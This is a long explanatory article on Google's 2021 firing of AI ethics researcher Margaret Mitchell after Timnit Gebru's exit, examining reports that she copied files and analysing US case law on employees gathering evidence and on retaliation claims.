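# Margaret Mitchell's 2021 firing from Google and the dispute over gathering evidence

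## From Gebru's exit to Mitchell's firing

Margaret Mitchell is a computer scientist who founded Google's Ethical AI team, which researched the social effects of artificial intelligence, and later led it with Timnit Gebru. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, eleven weeks after Gebru left in a dispute over a research paper the two had co-written. The company said Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Press reports, most of them based on unnamed sources, said she had used an automated script to collect material from her work account about Google's treatment of Gebru. Mitchell is now a researcher and chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard.

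### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell joined Google in November 2016 from Microsoft, where she had worked on an app that describes the world aloud to blind people. In 2017 two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked her to manage them, and the team grew from there, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. That April 2021 article draws on more than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She had co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black AI researchers, and had just published a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT showing that commercial software for detecting gender from faces worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women.

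The team's dozen or so members published research, advised product groups, and devised "model cards", short documents describing where an algorithm performs well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted the cards for some of its products.

Both leads also complained about Google itself. Over lunch in late 2018, they told Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, that managers excluded women and gave them lower positions than less-qualified men. Mitchell said that vague complaints to human resources about her personality had cost her a promotion. People familiar with the conversation told Bloomberg that Dean disputed that women were systematically placed too low, doubted that Mitchell's treatment had to do with her gender, and promised to follow up on other points. Simonite (2021) recounts in the Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that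 the two women and two colleagues circulated an internal document in 2019 about the treatment of women in Google's research teams. Mitchell had therefore been complaining to senior managers about discrimination for about two years before anyone at Google objected to a paper.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, AI systems trained on enormous collections of writing to produce text. Bender had not, and suggested they write a paper together. About a month later, seven authors, five of them at Google, submitted "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to a conference on fairness in computing. The title likens the models to parrots, which repeat language without understanding it.

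The Stochastic Parrots paper reviewed earlier work on the energy used to train language models and on the biases models acquire from text too plentiful for anyone to check. It contained no new experiments. It repeatedly mentioned BERT, a Google model that by then helped answer nearly all English-language searches. Simonite reports that Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then read her a list of objections aloud, because Kacholia had told him not to send it. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the unnamed reviewers thought the paper was too casual and too bleak, and said Google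 had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked her again to confirm the withdrawal.

Dean set out the company's case in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru disputed the two-week rule. She told CNN Business, in *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*, that her team had examined 140 recent papers and found that most were approved within a day of submission. Bender confirmed that the authors had also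 sent a draft to more than 30 researchers for comment.

Dean's complaint about missing citations does not easily explain an order to withdraw the paper. According to Simonite, many AI researchers pointed out that reviewers who find gaps in the references normally ask for a revision, which Gebru had offered to discuss. The conference later accepted the paper. Google employees gave Simonite other explanations, including the commercial importance of search and a turf war with other "responsible AI" groups, but it remains unclear who made the decision and why.

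### Fired or resigned

Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. She also wanted meetings with Dean and another executive about the treatment of researchers. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to steady her team. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), based on an interview with her two days later, describes this as a plan to resign after a transition period. Dean described the email less sympathetically to staff, saying Gebru had demanded to know every person consulted and their exact feedback.

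Gebru sent her second email to Brain Women and Allies, a mailing list inside Google's main AI lab. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody in charge was held accountable for the results. She said the order to retract the paper was a way of silencing her, and suggested that they consider what pressure could come from outside the company.

The next evening, one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. Kacholia had told the team that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation. Kacholia wrote separately to Gebru, declining the conditions and saying that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed because parts of the mailing-list email did not fit what Google expected of a manager.

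The two sides agree on nearly all of these facts. In Gebru's paraphrase, quoted in Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?*, she told Google that if it could not meet the conditions, "then I can work on a last date". Dean's paraphrase was that she "would leave Google and work on an end date". They disagree about whether this offer was a resignation. Google treats it as one that took effect when the company rejected the conditions. Gebru says she had not resigned and had meant to continue the discussion after her holiday. She later clarified that nobody at Google had explicitly told her she was fired, according to CNN Business' *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits after controversy*.

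Kacholia's message fits poorly with Google's claim that Gebru resigned. Gebru had proposed to leave on a date still to be agreed, but Google made her departure immediate and gave her conduct as the reason. Even if her first email counts as an offer to resign, Google did not accept it on her terms.

By March, nearly 2,700 Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Gebru. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised a review of her departure. In mid-December the Ethical AI team sent Pichai a list of demands that included an apology from Dean and Kacholia and a more senior post for Gebru. Mitchell, now leading the team alone, drafted an apology for Dean to use.

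### From the account lock to the firing

Mitchell criticised Google openly that winter, and she belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, which about 200 workers at Google and its parent company announced in early January. Shortly before Google began to investigate her, she emailed its press team, calling Gebru's firing "a really, really, really terrible decision", according to VentureBeat. She made the email public in early February, and in the accompanying tweet, quoted by The Vibes, she linked the firing to "sexism and discrimination".

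On Tuesday 19 January, according to the Indian news site Udayavani, Mitchell tweeted about a meeting that Pichai had planned with leaders of historically Black colleges and universities. She wrote that a company that kept alienating Black women could try to undo the damage or look for "more Black people to like you (the tokenism approach)". The same day, Gebru tweeted that Mitchell's work email seemed to have stopped working.

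Google confirmed the lock in a statement to the news site Axios, which broke the story. The company said that its security systems automatically lock an account when they detect a problem with its credentials or when activity triggers a rule about sensitive data. The day before the statement, it said, the systems had flagged an account that had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and passed them to "multiple external accounts". Exfiltration is a security term for moving data out of an organisation's systems without permission, whatever the motive.

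Axios reported that Mitchell posted her tweet "earlier Tuesday", so Google's "yesterday" should mean Monday 18 January. If Google's account is accurate, its systems flagged the files a day before she tweeted about Pichai, so the tweet cannot have caused the lock. The timing does not rule out the email to the press team as a cause, since it came before the investigation, though VentureBeat does not say by how many days.

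Google says its investigation began on 19 January, according to Reuters' *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. The company placed Mitchell on administrative leave, and the next day the union objected that Google had publicised claims it was still investigating. Alex Hanna, a researcher on Mitchell's team, said investigators also interviewed team members with little or no notice. Hanna told CNN Business that Mitchell and others had described these meetings as "interrogation sessions".

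On Thursday 18 February, while Mitchell was locked out, Google put ten teams, including the Ethical AI team, under Marian Croak. Croak, a Black vice president of engineering who had until then looked after the reliability of Google's sites, would report to Dean. A person familiar with the change told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Fortune (2021), that Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers. In a video announcing her appointment, Croak spoke of conflict in the field and asked for more diplomatic conversation. Several members of the Ethical AI team told VentureBeat that they had learned of the reorganisation from the press.

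On Friday 19 February Dean told staff that the review of Gebru's exit was over. He wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry. He acknowledged that the episode had led some women and Black employees to question their place at the company, but Bloomberg noted that he did not apologise to Gebru directly. Google kept the findings of the review to itself and announced changes of policy:

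- Performance reviews for vice presidents and above would take diversity goals into account.
- Google would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees.
- Human resources would review "sensitive" departures.
- Researchers would get a clearer process for approving papers.

Gebru replied on Twitter that Google now proposed to do some of the things she had presumably lost her job for requesting, while holding nobody accountable.

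Mitchell was still an employee when Axios published *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) that day, and Google declined to comment on her status. She tweeted "I'm fired" a few hours after Dean's apology. Gebru wrote that the notice had gone to Mitchell's personal email address. An unnamed source told Reuters that research director Zoubin Ghahramani and a company lawyer told the team about the firing in a hastily called meeting and gave little explanation. Google said that investigators and a review committee had recommended discipline. Mitchell attributes her dismissal to her advocacy on race and gender and her support for Gebru.

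Google had locked Mitchell out for about four and a half weeks, from 18 or 19 January to 19 February, though many reports say five. Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), VentureBeat and Gebru's tweet all use the larger figure. A likely source is a tweet that Mitchell posted just before announcing the firing. The National (2021) reproduces the tweet, which begins "End of week 5", and that Friday was the end of the fifth working week since the lock.

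### What the script did

Axios published the first account in January, when an unnamed source told it that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to look through "her messages" for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. This most naturally means Mitchell's own messages. Axios repeated the wording on 19 February in its story about Dean's memo. Later that day, its report of the firing, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, more loosely described an effort "to search corporate correspondence", which a reader could take to mean mail across the whole company. The article contains no new information to support that wider meaning, and the phrase is probably a paraphrase.

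Simonite's sources inside Google gave a narrower account in June. They said Mitchell wrote the script to retrieve notes she had kept in her own work Gmail account, documenting incidents she considered discriminatory. By this account, she already knew what the notes contained, whereas Axios's source described a search for examples. The two accounts are compatible, since a script can search a mailbox for both notes and messages.

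Neither Axios's source nor Simonite's described a search of other people's mailboxes.

A third version came from a person familiar with the situation, who told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending earlier emails between her and Gebru about their experiences of discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and to other email addresses. If that is right, at least one of the "multiple external accounts" Google cited may have been Mitchell's own. Bloomberg did not report who owned the other addresses. That matters because copying records to a private account is different from passing them to a journalist or a competitor.

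In one report, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Kahn (2021) writes that Mitchell herself said she had lost access after using automated software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Kahn does not quote her or say where she said it. She had not responded in January to Axios or to Fortune, where Kahn works, as Kahn (2021) noted in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*. She did not respond to Reuters on the day of the firing either, and VentureBeat got only a remark about her mood. Kahn may have heard the statement from her directly or attributed to her what Axios's source said. Until a quotation turns up, it is safer to attribute the description of the script to unnamed people.

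Google did not mention a script in its public statements. In January the company said that thousands of files had gone to several outside accounts. In February it described the contents as "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", but left out the number of files and the recipients. It also cited "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, which "included" the exfiltration, so there may have been others that it did not name.

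Parts of Google's description could fit the unnamed sources' accounts. Emails about discrimination are likely to name the colleagues involved, so a copy of Mitchell's own correspondence could well have contained private data about other employees. A script that saved whole threads with their attachments might also have produced thousands of files without her choosing each one. But this is conjecture, and the business-sensitive documents are harder to explain. None of the sources who described the script mentioned any. These documents may have been attachments to the emails, ordinary messages that Google classed as sensitive, or material unrelated to Gebru.

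### What Google did not make public

Only the files could settle this, and Google has not released them or a list of them. It also has not named the outside accounts, identified the rule that triggered the lock, or published the investigators' report or the review committee's reasons. The journalists who wrote about the script relied on people's descriptions of it, and none reported having seen it or the files.

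Mitchell hired lawyers after the firing. They issued a press release saying that Google had dismissed her after she raised concerns about "race and gender equity", Simonite reports. A web search turns up no lawsuit, government agency charge or settlement, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because court and agency dockets can hold cases that the press never covered. Settlements can also be private, as Google's was with the software engineer Laurence Berland. The US labor board had alleged that Google fired him for workplace activism. The settlement became known through agency records from a Freedom of Information Act request, but its terms stayed secret, Eidelson (2021) reported.

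## When an employee may copy company records as evidence

When Google said that an account had "exfiltrated" files, it used one word for searching records, copying them, sending the copies outside the company, and including other people's data. An employee can have a good reason for some of these acts but not others. Together they make up self-help evidence gathering, in which an employee copies an employer's records to support a complaint without waiting for a court or agency to order the employer to produce them.

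### Four acts, four justifications

An employee can most easily justify searching records she already has the right to read, but even then her purpose can matter. Catherine Netter, a Black Muslim jail supervisor in North Carolina, kept the personnel files of two subordinates in a cabinet in her shared office. She complained that the sheriff's office had disciplined her more harshly than others, and a county investigator asked her for evidence. She copied the two files and three more that she got through a co-worker, and the sheriff fired her. In *Netter v. Barnes*, Judge Motz (2018) wrote for a federal appeals court that Netter had no permission to look at the files for this purpose, even if the investigator was entitled to see them. Mitchell's position is stronger on this point if the reports are right that her script searched her own work account, because few people would expect to need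 permission to reread their own notes.

An employee can read a record without copying it, so she needs a further reason to make a copy. The usual reason is that she may not be able to read the record later.

An employee who loses a work laptop also loses any evidence stored only there, so the employee has to copy it outside the company at some point. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on who receives the copy. Sending it to a lawyer is easier to justify than sending it to a friend, because only the lawyer has a duty to keep a client's papers confidential.

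Copying other people's data raises a different problem, because they have not consented and may have no part in the dispute. But discrimination is hard to prove without some of this data. As Motz explains, an employee generally has to identify comparators, meaning colleagues of another race or sex in a similar position whom the employer treated differently, and records of pay and discipline are usually confidential. A colleague's privacy therefore cannot rule out copying altogether, but the employee does need to show how that colleague's record is relevant to her complaint.

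### Participation and opposition

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, also forbids retaliation, which means punishing an employee for a protected complaint or opposition. Its participation clause protects employees who take part in a formal charge, investigation or hearing under the Act. In the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that decided Netter's case, this protection covers even unreasonable conduct. The opposition clause covers a much wider range of conduct, including informal complaints to a manager, but only if the employee reasonably believes that she is opposing unlawful discrimination and opposes it in a reasonable way. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act, makes the same distinction in its 2016 guidance on retaliation.

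Neither clause is a defence to breaking a valid law. Netter argued that she had been participating in an investigation, and Motz sympathised with the difficulty of gathering evidence. But Netter lost because North Carolina makes it a misdemeanour to examine or copy a county personnel file without authority.

Mitchell is not known to have filed a charge before Google locked her account, so a court would probably treat her copying as opposition. She would then have to show that the copying was reasonable.

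### Whether the evidence would disappear

Hjelt writes in *Employer Confidentiality Policy Yields to Title VII's Participation Clause* that employees often forward work emails to a personal address because they fear, sometimes with good reason, that the employer will hide or destroy evidence.

In June 1990 Dennis O'Day, a 46-year-old employee at a McDonnell Douglas helicopter plant in Arizona, lost out on a promotion and blamed his age. That evening he went back to the plant and searched his supervisor's office, ostensibly for his own personnel file. He found a file marked "personal/sensitive" in a closed desk drawer and photocopied a handwritten list from it that ranked employees for layoff. He later showed the copy to a colleague who was due to lose his job. The company laid O'Day off a month after he missed the promotion. It had a policy of periodically destroying such papers, and it destroyed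 the handwritten list before he sued. In the lawsuit it produced only a typed, somewhat amended version.

In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Company* (1996), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that the law did not protect an employee who had searched a drawer, taken a list and shown it to a colleague. Judge Kozinski, writing for the court, accepted that O'Day had a legitimate interest in preserving evidence but called the search a serious breach of trust. He wrote that this interest did not explain why O'Day had shown the list to a colleague. When O'Day took the list, he also had no sign that the company would lay him off, and Kozinski wrote that the opposition clause "is not an insurance policy". The case concerned age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute, but Kozinski applied the same balancing test as under Title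 VII.

The point about timing seems unfair to O'Day, because the original list might no longer have existed if he had waited for the layoff before looking for it. The other two points are stronger, but neither fits what the press reported about Mitchell. Her script reportedly searched her own account for material about events that had already happened. Whether she showed the files to anyone depends on who owned the outside accounts.

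Locking an account does not delete what is in it, and Google presumably still had the originals of whatever Mitchell copied, but the lock stopped her from checking what was there. That matters, as Motz explains, because an employee cannot issue subpoenas and has no right to review what the EEOC collects. If she sues, she can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, but she has to know what to ask for. A list of dates, senders and subjects would meet much of that need and expose less than copies of the emails, though it would not help if the employer later deleted the emails.

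### Confidentiality and the other ways to complain

Karen Laughlin was secretary to the manager of Washington National Airport. In September 1994 she noticed two papers on his desk. One was an unsigned warning, date-stamped three weeks earlier, to a supervisor whom her friend Kathy LaSauce had accused of retaliation. The other was a letter offering that supervisor a job in El Paso. Laughlin concluded that the manager and the supervisor had colluded to suppress the results of an internal investigation. She copied both papers and sent them to LaSauce, who had just resigned and had not asked for them. The airport authority fired Laughlin in 1996, after it learned what she had done.

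In *Laughlin v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority*, trial judge Payne (1997) ruled against Laughlin and thought even a balancing test was too generous. He wrote that courts should presume such copying is unprotected unless the employee has specific evidence that she had no alternative. Laughlin could have gone to another manager, the board, the grievance office, the EEOC or a lawyer.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the result in 1998, in an opinion by Judge Williams. As Motz later recounted, the court easily concluded that the security of sensitive personnel documents outweighed Laughlin's interest in giving them to a former co-worker.

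Payne gives a good reason for confidentiality. Managers need to be able to draft a severe warning, reconsider and not send it, and they will be less candid on paper if a secretary may post the draft to the person who complained. This reason is much weaker for notes that Mitchell wrote herself, or for emails she had sent or received, because Google could not keep their contents secret from her. Google could still object to her storing them where other people might read them, particularly if they named colleagues who had spoken to her in confidence.

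He is less convincing about the alternatives. He wrote that it would be "unlikely and, indeed, foolish" for an employer to retaliate against someone who used the proper channels, but he cited no evidence, and whether the employer retaliated is usually what the parties to a retaliation case dispute. Mitchell had already used such channels when she and Gebru complained to Jeff Dean.

The courts' power to order disclosure also cannot always replace a copy. The airport authority did not produce the written warning in LaSauce's own lawsuit, and Laughlin argued that this proved the authority had destroyed it. Payne replied that she could not have known this when she took the document, and that there was nothing suspicious about destroying an unsigned draft. He may be right on both points, but a court cannot make a company produce a draft it has already thrown away, even if it did so innocently.

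### The six Niswander factors

The most detailed test comes from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Kathleen Niswander handled claims from home for the Cincinnati Insurance Company and joined a class action accusing it of paying women less. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked class members for any documents that might support the case. Niswander sent them papers that included confidential claim files with personal information about policyholders. The company fired her in December 2005, after the lawyers handed over the papers in discovery.

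Niswander admitted that the papers had no bearing on equal pay. She said they supported a different complaint, which she had not yet made, that the company was retaliating against her for joining the class action. The papers did not prove retaliation either. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Court Upholds Termination after Privacy Violation During Discrimination Litigation* (2008), she admitted that she wanted them to remind her of particular incidents, and the court considered this admission fatal to her claim.

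Judge Gilman wrote the opinion, which upheld the dismissal of her case. Plunkett Cooney's *Terminating Employees for Breach of a Confidentiality Policy may be Illegal* sets out the six factors that the court used to decide whether handing over confidential documents was reasonable:

1. how the employee obtained the documents;
2. who received them;
3. what they contained, meaning both how confidential they were and how relevant to the complaint;
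4. why she handed them over, including whether she was answering a discovery request;
5. how far the employer's privacy policy reached;
6. whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

According to Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case Involving an Employee's Disclosure* (2008), only the first two factors even arguably favoured Niswander. Sending documents to a lawyer is therefore not enough to protect an employee if the documents are irrelevant. On the sixth factor, the court said she could have written notes about the incidents instead of sending claim files to jog her memory. The law firm Plunkett Cooney warned employers not to read too much into the result, because the firing might have been unlawful if the documents had supported the pay claim.

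The Sixth Circuit also requires employees to act reasonably when they disclose confidential information in a formal proceeding. Motz rejected that approach because Title VII protects participation "in any manner". An employee who gives the EEOC a confidential document may therefore have more protection in North Carolina than in Ohio.

### When an employee wins despite the copying

Joyce Quinlan copied far more than Niswander and won. She was the executive director of human resources at Curtiss-Wright, a New Jersey company, and sued for sex discrimination after it passed her over for promotion. She copied more than 1,800 confidential documents and gave them to her lawyers, who used one, her boss's performance appraisal, to question a witness under oath. Curtiss-Wright then fired her. It had taken no action over her copying before the questioning, Ogletree Deakins reports.

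In a 5-to-2 decision, *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that state law protected the lawyers' use of the appraisal in Quinlan's lawsuit but not her copying of it. The court found enough evidence that the company had fired her because her lawyers had used the appraisal, and it reinstated the jury's verdict in her favour, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim for Employee*.

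Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers with Little Protection* (2010) calls the court's test "murky". This is a fair criticism, because an employer may fire someone for copying a document but not for using it in court, and it might learn of both on the same day. The distinction is still useful because a court must ask which of the two the employer was punishing.

Sometimes the employer discovers the copying only after it has fired the employee for another reason. The US Supreme Court dealt with this in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing* (1995), which Kozinski summarises. A longtime employee had copied confidential financial papers as "insurance" in case the company fired her. When it did, she sued for age discrimination, and the company learned about the papers from her testimony. The court held that the discovery did not excuse unlawful discrimination but did reduce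 what she could recover. An employee in this position generally cannot get her job back or receive pay for future lost earnings, and her back pay stops on the day the employer found out. To get this reduction, the employer must prove that it would have fired her for the copying, not merely that its rules allowed it to.

O'Day kept his discrimination claim for this reason, even though the Ninth Circuit held that his employer could have fired him over the list. Google could not use the McKennon rule for the files it flagged in January 2021, because it knew about them before it fired Mitchell. The rule would matter only if Google discovered further misconduct after firing her.

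### The factors applied to Mitchell

The table applies the six factors to two versions of what Mitchell did. In the milder version, she copied only her own notes about discrimination and sent them to a lawyer. In the other, she sent thousands of files of different kinds to several outside accounts, as Google's statements suggest. The milder version is hypothetical, because no one has reported that a lawyer received anything.

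| Factor | Only her own notes, to a lawyer | Thousands of mixed files, to several accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How she obtained them | From her own mailbox. For her. | For her if they all came from her mailbox, against her if the script went further. |
| Who received them | Her lawyer. For her. | Depends on who owned the accounts. |
| Content | Relevant, with few business secrets. For her. | Business documents and private data, much of it probably irrelevant. Against her. |
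| Why she handed them over | To support a complaint, though not in answer to a discovery request. Leans towards her. | No single reason is likely to explain every file. Against her. |
| Reach of the policy | Unclear. | Probably covers most of the files. Against her. |
| Other ways to preserve the evidence | Some, but worse ones. Roughly even. | She could have copied much less. Against her. |

Mitchell would have a good chance of protection in the milder version, and a stronger position than Niswander, whose papers had nothing to do with the claim her lawyers were pursuing. If Simonite's sources are right, Mitchell had also followed the Sixth Circuit's recommendation to write notes about incidents, though she kept them in her work account. She could have rewritten them at home from memory, but notes made at the time are better evidence.

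Google has not said which confidentiality provisions Mitchell broke, so it is unclear whether its rules cover even her own notes. The automatic lock on her account does not show that company policy forbids an employee to keep a copy of them. If the policy covers everything in a work account, the fifth factor counts against her, though a court might give less weight to a rule that broad.

If Mitchell copied thousands of files, she would probably lose the argument that her copying was protected opposition. Her reasons for taking the notes would not justify taking business documents from the same mailbox. Using a script would weaken her argument further if it copied files indiscriminately. The number of files matters less than their content. A few thousand emails between Mitchell and Gebru about discrimination would be easier to defend than ten product plans. Even so, Quinlan's case shows that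 an employee whose copying was not protected can still win if the employer fired her for something the law does protect.

A list of the files and the names of the account holders would settle most of this. The list would show how much of the material concerned discrimination and whether the script had gone beyond Mitchell's own mailbox. The names matter almost as much, because a personal Google Drive is private, though less secure than a lawyer's office. No one has reported that any of the accounts belonged to a former colleague, but if one did, the case would look more like Laughlin's.

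Niswander does not bind courts in California, where Google has its headquarters. O'Day is the closer precedent for a federal claim there. In that case, the court weighed the employee's reasons against the employer's interest in a "harmonious and efficient" workplace, without listing factors. A judge could easily distinguish O'Day's search of a supervisor's drawer from an employee's search of her own notes. Kozinski's objection to collecting documents that might be useful later would be harder to overcome if Mitchell copied much more than her complaint needed. A claim under California's discrimination law would depend on the decisions of state courts, which do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on state law.

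## Whether the firing enforced a rule or punished a critic

A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that is not the real one. If Mitchell never moved confidential files, Google's explanation was a pretext. It could have been a pretext even if she did, because a company can overlook a breach by most employees but act on the same breach by a critic. Or Google may have fired her both for moving the files and for what she had said about the company. Neither proof that Mitchell broke a rule nor proof that executives resented her would therefore settle why she lost her job.

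### How courts treat two motives

Courts traditionally looked for a single true reason for a firing. Under a three-step method from a 1973 Supreme Court case, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, the employee first shows that she did something the law protects and that her employer punished her for it. The employer then offers a lawful reason, and the employee has to prove that it is a pretext. The method works badly when the employer had both a lawful reason and an unlawful one.

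The U.S. Supreme Court set the test for Title VII retaliation claims in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). Naiel Nassar, a doctor of Middle Eastern descent, had arranged to keep working at an affiliated hospital when he resigned from the university in a letter accusing a supervisor of religious and racial harassment. Upset that the letter had humiliated the supervisor, her boss told the hospital that its agreement with the university reserved such posts for university staff, and the hospital withdrew its offer.

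Justice Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, held that an employee must prove "but-for" causation, meaning that the employer would not have acted as it did without the wish to retaliate. If the university would have enforced the agreement against anyone, Nassar should lose, even if the boss also wanted to punish him. Mitchell's case raises a similar question about whether Google would have enforced its security policy against anyone.

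Kennedy worried that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work might make an unfounded complaint of discrimination, then call the firing retaliation. That concern hardly applies to Mitchell, who had complained to Jeff Dean about the treatment of women two years before the security alert.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting with three colleagues, pointed out that an employee can prove discrimination itself by showing that race or sex was one motive among several. A jury might therefore have to apply a lenient test to a claim that Google fired Mitchell because she is a woman and a strict test to a claim that it fired her for complaining about sexism, a combination Ginsburg expected to baffle jurors.

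California law is more favorable to employees. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. She can report it to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. Under section 1102.6, she must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the firing. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

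Some courts continued to use the older three-step method. One of them ruled against Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer. Lawson said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that a retailer would have to sell it at a discount. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. The supervisor continued to oversee his evaluations and later recommended firing him for poor performance. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that Lawson did not have to prove the performance reason was a pretext. An employee can meet her burden even if the employer's stated reason is genuine, as long as retaliation also contributed.

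Suppose Google had good grounds to discipline Mitchell, but an executive she had complained about pushed for dismissal instead of a warning. Under federal law, she would have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Under the California statute, she would only have to prove that her complaints contributed to the firing, and Google would then have to prove that it would have fired her regardless. The California rule seems fairer, because Google has the records of how it punished other employees.

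Neither law protects every kind of criticism. Section 1102.5 covers reports to the people it lists, which fits Mitchell's complaints to Dean but not a public tweet. Title VII can protect public opposition to discrimination, but not a general complaint about research censorship.

The explanations of Mitchell's firing differ in how much legal protection they would give her. She tweeted that Gebru's firing had traumatised her team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma", BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. TIME, in the introduction to a later interview, connected both women's departures with the Stochastic Parrots paper. Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* did the same but noted that Google disputes this version. The lawyers' explanation gives her the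 best legal claim. A paper about the risks of language models does not report discrimination at Google, so she would have much less protection if the company had fired her only for co-writing it.

### Google's case

Google argues that it fired Mitchell for breaching its rules on sensitive data after its software detected the breach and investigators and a review committee recommended discipline.

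Google had such rules, but if they are broad enough to cover an employee's own notes, managers have a lot of room to choose whom to punish.

The automatic alert is Google's best evidence that it was enforcing a rule. If the alert worked as Google described, a large transfer of files triggered it, regardless of whether Mitchell had criticised the head of AI research, and no executive singled her out for it. However, the software only locked her account, and people decided to fire her. Google has not disclosed what happened to other employees whose accounts the system locked.

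The role of the investigators and the committee would support Google's claim that it enforced a rule if they were independent of the people Mitchell had criticised. According to Reuters, Google said the firing followed their "disciplinary recommendations", which could mean dismissal or something milder. Google has not named them or said whether Dean, whom Mitchell had publicly criticised, took any part. In Lawson's case, one of the two managers who recommended firing him was the supervisor he had reported.

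Managers may also have reached a view early. An anonymous Google employee said that management had reprimanded Mitchell on Tuesday 19 January, the day the investigation began, according to Business Insider's *Google says it is investigating an AI ethicist for sharing sensitive documents* (2021). But the employee may only have meant the conversation in which Google told Mitchell why it had locked her account.

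When CNN asked Mitchell about Google's allegations after the firing, she said "most of that is news to me", Gizmodo reported. Google says it explained the file transfers to her in January, so she may have meant the other violations, which Google first mentioned publicly in February. If nobody had raised those with her, the inquiry was unfair because she had no chance to answer them, but Google could still have fired her for the reason it gave.

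To show that it fired Mitchell because of the breach, Google would need to point to employees who moved similar files, had not criticised the company, and were also fired. It has not published any such comparison.

### The case for retaliation

Mitchell's criticism gave Google a motive to punish her. According to Fortune (2021), she had pinned to her Twitter profile a link to a document she had written blaming racism and sexism for Gebru's firing. She had also warned that Google's new review of papers on "sensitive topics" could lead to censorship. Business Insider reports that in the week before the alert, she tweeted that she was compiling a document for Dean and other leaders about "critical issues" from Gebru's firing. She planned to publish everything she and Gebru agreed on.

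Google could answer that Mitchell had criticised it since December and kept her job. That point is reasonable for her earlier remarks, but less so for the new document, which could have brought the company more bad publicity.

Mitchell's tweet about Sundar Pichai's meeting with historically Black colleges is weaker evidence for her supporters, because the alert seems to have come the day before it, on Monday 18 January. Google told Axios that its systems had detected the transfers "yesterday", so the date depends on when Google said this. Business Insider reports that a spokesperson confirmed the lock late on Tuesday, and the article's Indian edition is timed at 11:22 on Wednesday morning, which was 9:52 on Tuesday evening in California. VentureBeat reports that news of Pichai's meeting emerged only on Tuesday, so Mitchell is unlikely to have tweeted about it earlier.

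No outside record confirms Google's date for the alert. Even if the date is right, the tweet could have affected the punishment, because Google took another month to decide on it.

Mitchell announced the "critical issues" document at most about a week before the alert. The timing could suggest retaliation, but it would also fit if she was copying material for the document and the copying set off the alert, without anyone at Google wanting to punish her.

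Mitchell's union, the Alphabet Workers Union, accused Google of trying to damage her reputation. Its *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021) called the company's comment to Axios "a notable departure" from Google's usual refusal to discuss personnel matters. Google could reply that Gebru had already made the lock on Mitchell's account public and that reporters were asking about it. Even so, it could have confirmed an investigation without saying that the account had "exfiltrated thousands of files". The comment suggests that Google wanted to defend itself in public, but a company might do that whether or not it was retaliating.

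Google's failure to publish its findings is weaker evidence that the firing punished a critic. Employers rarely publish disciplinary reports, and this one might have identified the colleagues whose private data Mitchell allegedly copied. But Google published its conclusion, and nobody outside the company can check it without the findings.

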